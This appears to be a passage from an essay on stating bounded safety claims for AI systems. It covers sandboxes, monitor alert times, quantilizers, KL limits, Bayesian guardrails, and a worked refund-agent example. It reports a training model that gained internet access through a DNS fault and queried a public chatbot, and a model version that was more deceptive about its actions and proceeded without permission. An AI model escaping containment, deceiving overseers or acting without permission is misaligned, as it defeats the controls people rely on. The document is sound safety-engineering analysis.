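A bank that refuses to pay out more than 500 euros a day limits a model's spending even if the model disobeys its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes outside limits on a much larger scale. Since the Hugging Face breach, the company has trained its leading models without live internet access. It restricts what each model may do, isolates the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test these limits by trying to break out.

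Even a carefully built limit can have a flaw. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access because DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, was misconfigured. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The author of a worst-case statement should record who tested each limit, how, and what would contain the damage if it failed.

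Monitoring can also limit a loss, but only if something else restricts how fast the loss can grow. If *r* is the maximum rate of loss and *t* is the time from the first warning to a complete stop, then the loss in that time is at most

$$L \le r \times t$$

This is the same calculation as for the inflow from a compressor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show within the next 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. ITHome reports that a separate control can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order.

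Suppose an agent monitored in this way could lose at most 500 euros a minute. It could lose up to 30,000 euros in the hour before the order and about 290 more in the last 35 seconds. An automatic pause at the first alert would therefore reduce the worst case far more than a faster switch would. This total excludes anything the agent does before the monitor notices a problem, so it sets no limit on losses if the monitor never notices.

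### Measure ability and add a margin

Testers should use the best harness available and the largest budget a likely attacker could afford, and they should fine-tune the model if its users will be able to. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models could usually complete tasks about seven times as long with the larger token budget as with the smaller one. An author who has only the smaller-budget result would therefore need a safety margin of at least a factor of seven to account for the budget alone.

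Engineers at PNNL allow 1.2 times a relief valve's setting because they have long experience with valves. Nobody has comparable experience with new AI models, so the margin for them is largely a judgement. It also cannot cover a kind of failure that no test looks for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

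Some developers would like one general measure of ability. In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared capability thresholds based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always hesitates between eight equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Developers can measure perplexity before they give a model any tools, which makes it attractive as a bounding quantity.

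According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two systems with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, so a given perplexity would not correspond to a fixed level of potential harm. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests and to focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model. Used this way, perplexity could help decide which models need closer scrutiny, much as training compute does.

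### Forecasting rare behaviour

To forecast harms too rare to appear in a test, Jones and colleagues first estimated the probability *p* that the model would respond to each test request in the harmful way. They then looked only at the riskiest requests and fitted a straight line to the relationship between

$$-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and the logarithm of the share of requests that were at least that risky. If the line continues, −ln *p* for the riskiest request shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

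Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a *p* of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the highest *p* will be 10<sup>−4.5</sup> for 10,000 requests, about 10<sup>−3.4</sup> for 100,000 and about 10<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 1 in 340, for a million. A company that had tested only 1,000 requests might never have seen the harmful answer, but it could forecast that some customer's request will produce it fairly readily.

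The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as the tests used, which is impressive for an extrapolation. But individual forecasts can still be too low, and the linear trend is not guaranteed to continue beyond that range. A safety case should therefore treat a forecast as one of its measured quantities and give it its own margin for error.

### Arguing that a model cannot do it

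An *inability argument* is the argument that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists it as one of four kinds of safety argument. The other three are that outside controls would prevent the harm, that the system can be trusted not to cause it, and that credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

For cyber attacks, an author might list the ways a model could help an attacker and choose test tasks that should be easier than the real attacks. If the model fails these tasks despite strong elicitation, the author infers that it would also fail at the real attacks. This inference needs its own evidence, since a task that is easier for people may not be easier for a model.

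Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize one published cyber safety case for supporting its claim that a system poses no risk of new cyber attacks directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. They also object that such safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Aerospace engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on decisions throughout its design that made a crash less likely, as well as on tests in which it did not crash.

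The criticism is fair, although AI developers can cite fewer design decisions of this kind. A developer who had filtered hazardous material out of the training data could offer that as a reason, but would still have to show that the model could not work out the missing knowledge or receive it in a prompt.

Inability arguments also fail once a model can do the harmful thing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards before release at both levels, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra might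 meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company gave it that rating in September.

OpenAI's safety case for Astra therefore has to argue that safeguards would prevent or contain a serious cyber attack, because it cannot argue that the model is unable to carry one out. An inability argument may still work for a weaker model or another kind of harm. It may also support one step of a larger argument, such as the claim that a model cannot secretly disable a particular monitor.

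Stronger models also weaken the argument that a weaker model is unable to cause a given harm, because a weaker model that can query a stronger one gains some of its capabilities. During the breach of 20 September, the agent used its internet access to query a public chatbot. An inability argument for a model with internet access has to account for such help, unless the operator blocks it.

### Choosing from a trusted baseline

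A few bounds hold however capable the model is. The best known comes from Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers*, presented in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem it addresses with a program designed to make as much money as possible on the stock market. If the program's objective doesn't penalize a market crash, the program has no reason to avoid causing one.

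A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution *D*, such as the trades a careful human trader might make. It ranks these trades by expected profit, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how likely the trader was to choose it. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trader. As *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to always choosing the most profitable trade the trader might make.

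Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c*(*a*) is the harm from action *a*, which cannot be negative, and *Q* is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. With *q* = 0.01, a harm that the trader would cause once in a million choices has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on each choice.

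This bound resembles the one for software that controls a compressor. The analyst does not need to know which trades are harmful or whether the program ranks them sensibly. The factor could not exceed 100 even if a saboteur wrote the ranking. The bound also limits how much good the program can do. If only one in 10,000 of the trader's ideas is brilliant, the program will pick a brilliant one at most 1 per cent of the time.

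The trader's own rate of harm still has to be estimated. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials with no harm.

The bound weakens quickly when a program makes a series of choices. Suppose a market crash requires ten particular trades in a row, and the program applies the method to each trade separately. Each trade can become 100 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become

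$$100^{10} = 10^{20}$$

times as likely. A sequence that the trader would follow once in a billion billion tries could then have any probability up to 1, so the bound is empty. The program could instead rank complete ten-step plans and choose among the top hundredth of those, which would keep the factor at 100. But someone would have to supply a trusted distribution of complete plans, including what to do if the market changes halfway through.

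In a simpler version that is practical today, a trusted model writes 100 options and a more capable model picks one. By the repeated-attempt formula, the chance that the chosen option is harmful is at most 100 times the rate at which the trusted model writes harmful options, however the more capable model chooses.

### Staying close to a learned baseline

When developers train a language model with rewards, they often penalize it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They usually measure the distance between the new model π and the baseline *D* as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

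$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}$$

This is an average, so it allows one rare action to become much more common if the rest of the model's behaviour stays nearly the same. If the baseline causes some harm with probability ε and the new model with probability *p*, a divergence of at most *k* guarantees only that

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \le k$$

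With a divergence limit of *k* = 1, the probability *p* of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to 9.5 per cent. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can have a divergence of up to ln 100, or about 4.6, but it keeps the probability of the same harm to at most 0.01 per cent. Limiting the largest increase in any action's probability therefore protects far better against rare harms than limiting the average increase.

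Both kinds of limit assume that the baseline is safe. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) explains why this may be false when the baseline is a model trained to predict a trusted person. The model may predict the person very well in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it cannot rule out much, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do.

Suppose a model of the careful trader, under market conditions absent from its training data, gives a ruinous trade a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then make that trade 10 per cent of the time, although the real trader never would. A program that benefits from the model's uncertainty could even create such conditions itself by first making a few harmless but unusual trades. Its behaviour would then be very different from the real trader's, even though it had stayed close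 to the model.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious baseline, which would permit an action only if the person might plausibly take it according to every credible prediction, and would otherwise require asking the person. Their argument concerns an idealized learner, so it doesn't show how often real models fail in this way, but it does show that an author should test the baseline in situations the stronger model could create, or prevent the model from creating them.

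### The Bayesian harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) analyses a *guardrail*, a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It gives each theory a starting weight, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of theories that predict its observations well and lower the others.

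The guardrail computes the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible and uses the highest value, not the average. If this exceeds a threshold, it blocks the action.

The proof depends on how unlikely it is that evidence will mislead the guardrail badly about the true theory. Let *w*<sub>0</sub> be the true theory's starting weight and *w<sub>t</sub>* its weight after *t* observations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

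$$w_t \ge \delta\, w_0 \quad \text{at every time } t$$

For δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value, *w*<sub>0</sub>. If the guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least δ*w*<sub>0</sub>, the true theory therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of always staying on the list. While it is on the list, the highest probability of harm given by any listed theory is at least as high as the true probability. The weights add up to 1, so the list can contain at most 1/(δ*w*<sub>0</sub>) theories, which is 100,000 for a starting weight of 1 in 1,000.

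The result holds at all times simultaneously and does not require the observations to be independent. It therefore suits an agent whose actions affect what happens next, whereas a bound that assumes independent trials may not.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note, sets out the assumptions behind the guardrail's bound on harm. The list of theories must be countable and include the true theory with a starting weight above zero, and each theory must treat harm as something that either happens or doesn't. If the true theory is missing, the proof doesn't provide even a weaker guarantee. The note argues that this makes the bound circular, because to know that the list includes an accurate theory of everything relevant to harm, a developer would already need the understanding of the world that the guardrail was supposed to make unnecessary.

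The forum LessWrong rejected the note under its rule against text written with the help of language models, so the note has no authority of its own, but readers can check its reasoning against the theorem. The criticism is right for an assistant that might do anything on the internet, but too strong for narrow tasks. For example, programmers can list every way a simple payment system might respond to an order, and could reasonably expect one of these descriptions to be accurate.

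Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is on the list, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a billion, the list may contain up to 100 billion theories. Some of them will probably predict disaster from almost any action, and a guardrail that blocks every action prevents harm but also stops the system from doing anything useful.

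### State what ends the claim

A safety claim should end with the conditions under which people must stop relying on it. For an AI system, these would normally include:

- a new version of the model, or any further training
- a change to the harness, the tools or the number of copies
- the discovery of a way around one of the limits
- a test result or an incident that exceeds the margin
- a fixed date, because other people's methods and models keep improving

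A model's safety test results may not hold for the next version, even one that comes only a few weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled its release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies similar rules to training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

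Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, details the rules. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new security flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.

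The dissenting report is a good way to look for the kind of omission that ruined the Castle Bravo forecast, because the people who built an argument may not notice what it leaves out. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Thezvi thinks following all of them would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks, and the same concern applies to an agent's access list.

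### A claim for one agent

Suppose a shop that sells electric heaters uses a powerful model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message and order, sets the refund amount, and picks one of ten replies written by a smaller model that the shop has tested thoroughly. The powerful model cannot write its own text. The shop's bank refuses to pay out more than 500 euros per calendar day on the powerful model's instructions.

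The shop has recalled some heaters because they can catch fire. It is worried about losing money on refunds and about sending replies that tell customers to keep using a recalled heater. Testers spent about 830 hours reading 300,000 of the smaller model's drafts about recalled heaters, at ten seconds each, and found no dangerous ones. This gives 95 per cent confidence that at most one such draft in 100,000 is dangerous.

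The harness allows the agent to answer 100 messages a month about recalled heaters and passes the rest to staff. Staff also answer any follow-up questions, so the agent cannot steer a customer into a strange conversation where the smaller model's drafts might be less reliable. Finally, the shop assumes that real questions are at most five times as likely as the test questions to produce a dangerous draft. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a month is then at most

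$$100 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 5 = 0.05$$

The shop could state its claim as follows: "In any 30 days, the agent pays out at most 15,500 euros in refunds. In any month, the chance that it tells a customer to keep using a recalled heater is at most 5 per cent. Both statements lapse after six months, or sooner if a dangerous reply occurs or anyone changes either model, the harness, the bank's limit or the agent's access."

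| Part of the claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays out at most 500 euros a day | Measured | The bank refused test refunds above the limit |
| The agent has no other way to move money | Assumed | A list of its accounts and connections, which an unknown flaw could make incomplete |
| Refunds total at most 15,500 euros in 30 days | Proved, given the two rows above | Thirty days can include parts of 31 calendar days |
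| At most 1 draft in 100,000 is dangerous | Measured, with 95% confidence | No dangerous drafts among 300,000 |
| Picking from ten drafts raises the risk at most tenfold | Proved | The repeated-attempt formula |
| The agent answers at most 100 such messages a month | Measured | Staff tested the counter with extra messages |
| Real questions are at most five times as risky as test questions | Assumed | The shop's judgement |
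| The chance of a dangerous reply is at most 5% a month | Proved, given the four rows above | Multiplication |

The refund claim is stronger because it limits the loss itself and because its main assumption concerns a short list of connections that an outsider could inspect. The other claim limits only how likely a dangerous reply is. One such reply could lead to a fatal fire, and nothing in the table limits how many people the fire might kill.

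The factor of five is also doubtful, because harmless rewording changed the risk by far more than that in Angell and colleagues' tests. A few oddly worded questions could make the true risk much higher than 5 per cent. More testing would help, but it would be better to have the order system recognize recalled heaters by their product numbers and send every owner the same warning, written by staff. Neither model would then have any part in the reply, and the shop would need to check only the warning, the list of product numbers and the program that matches them.
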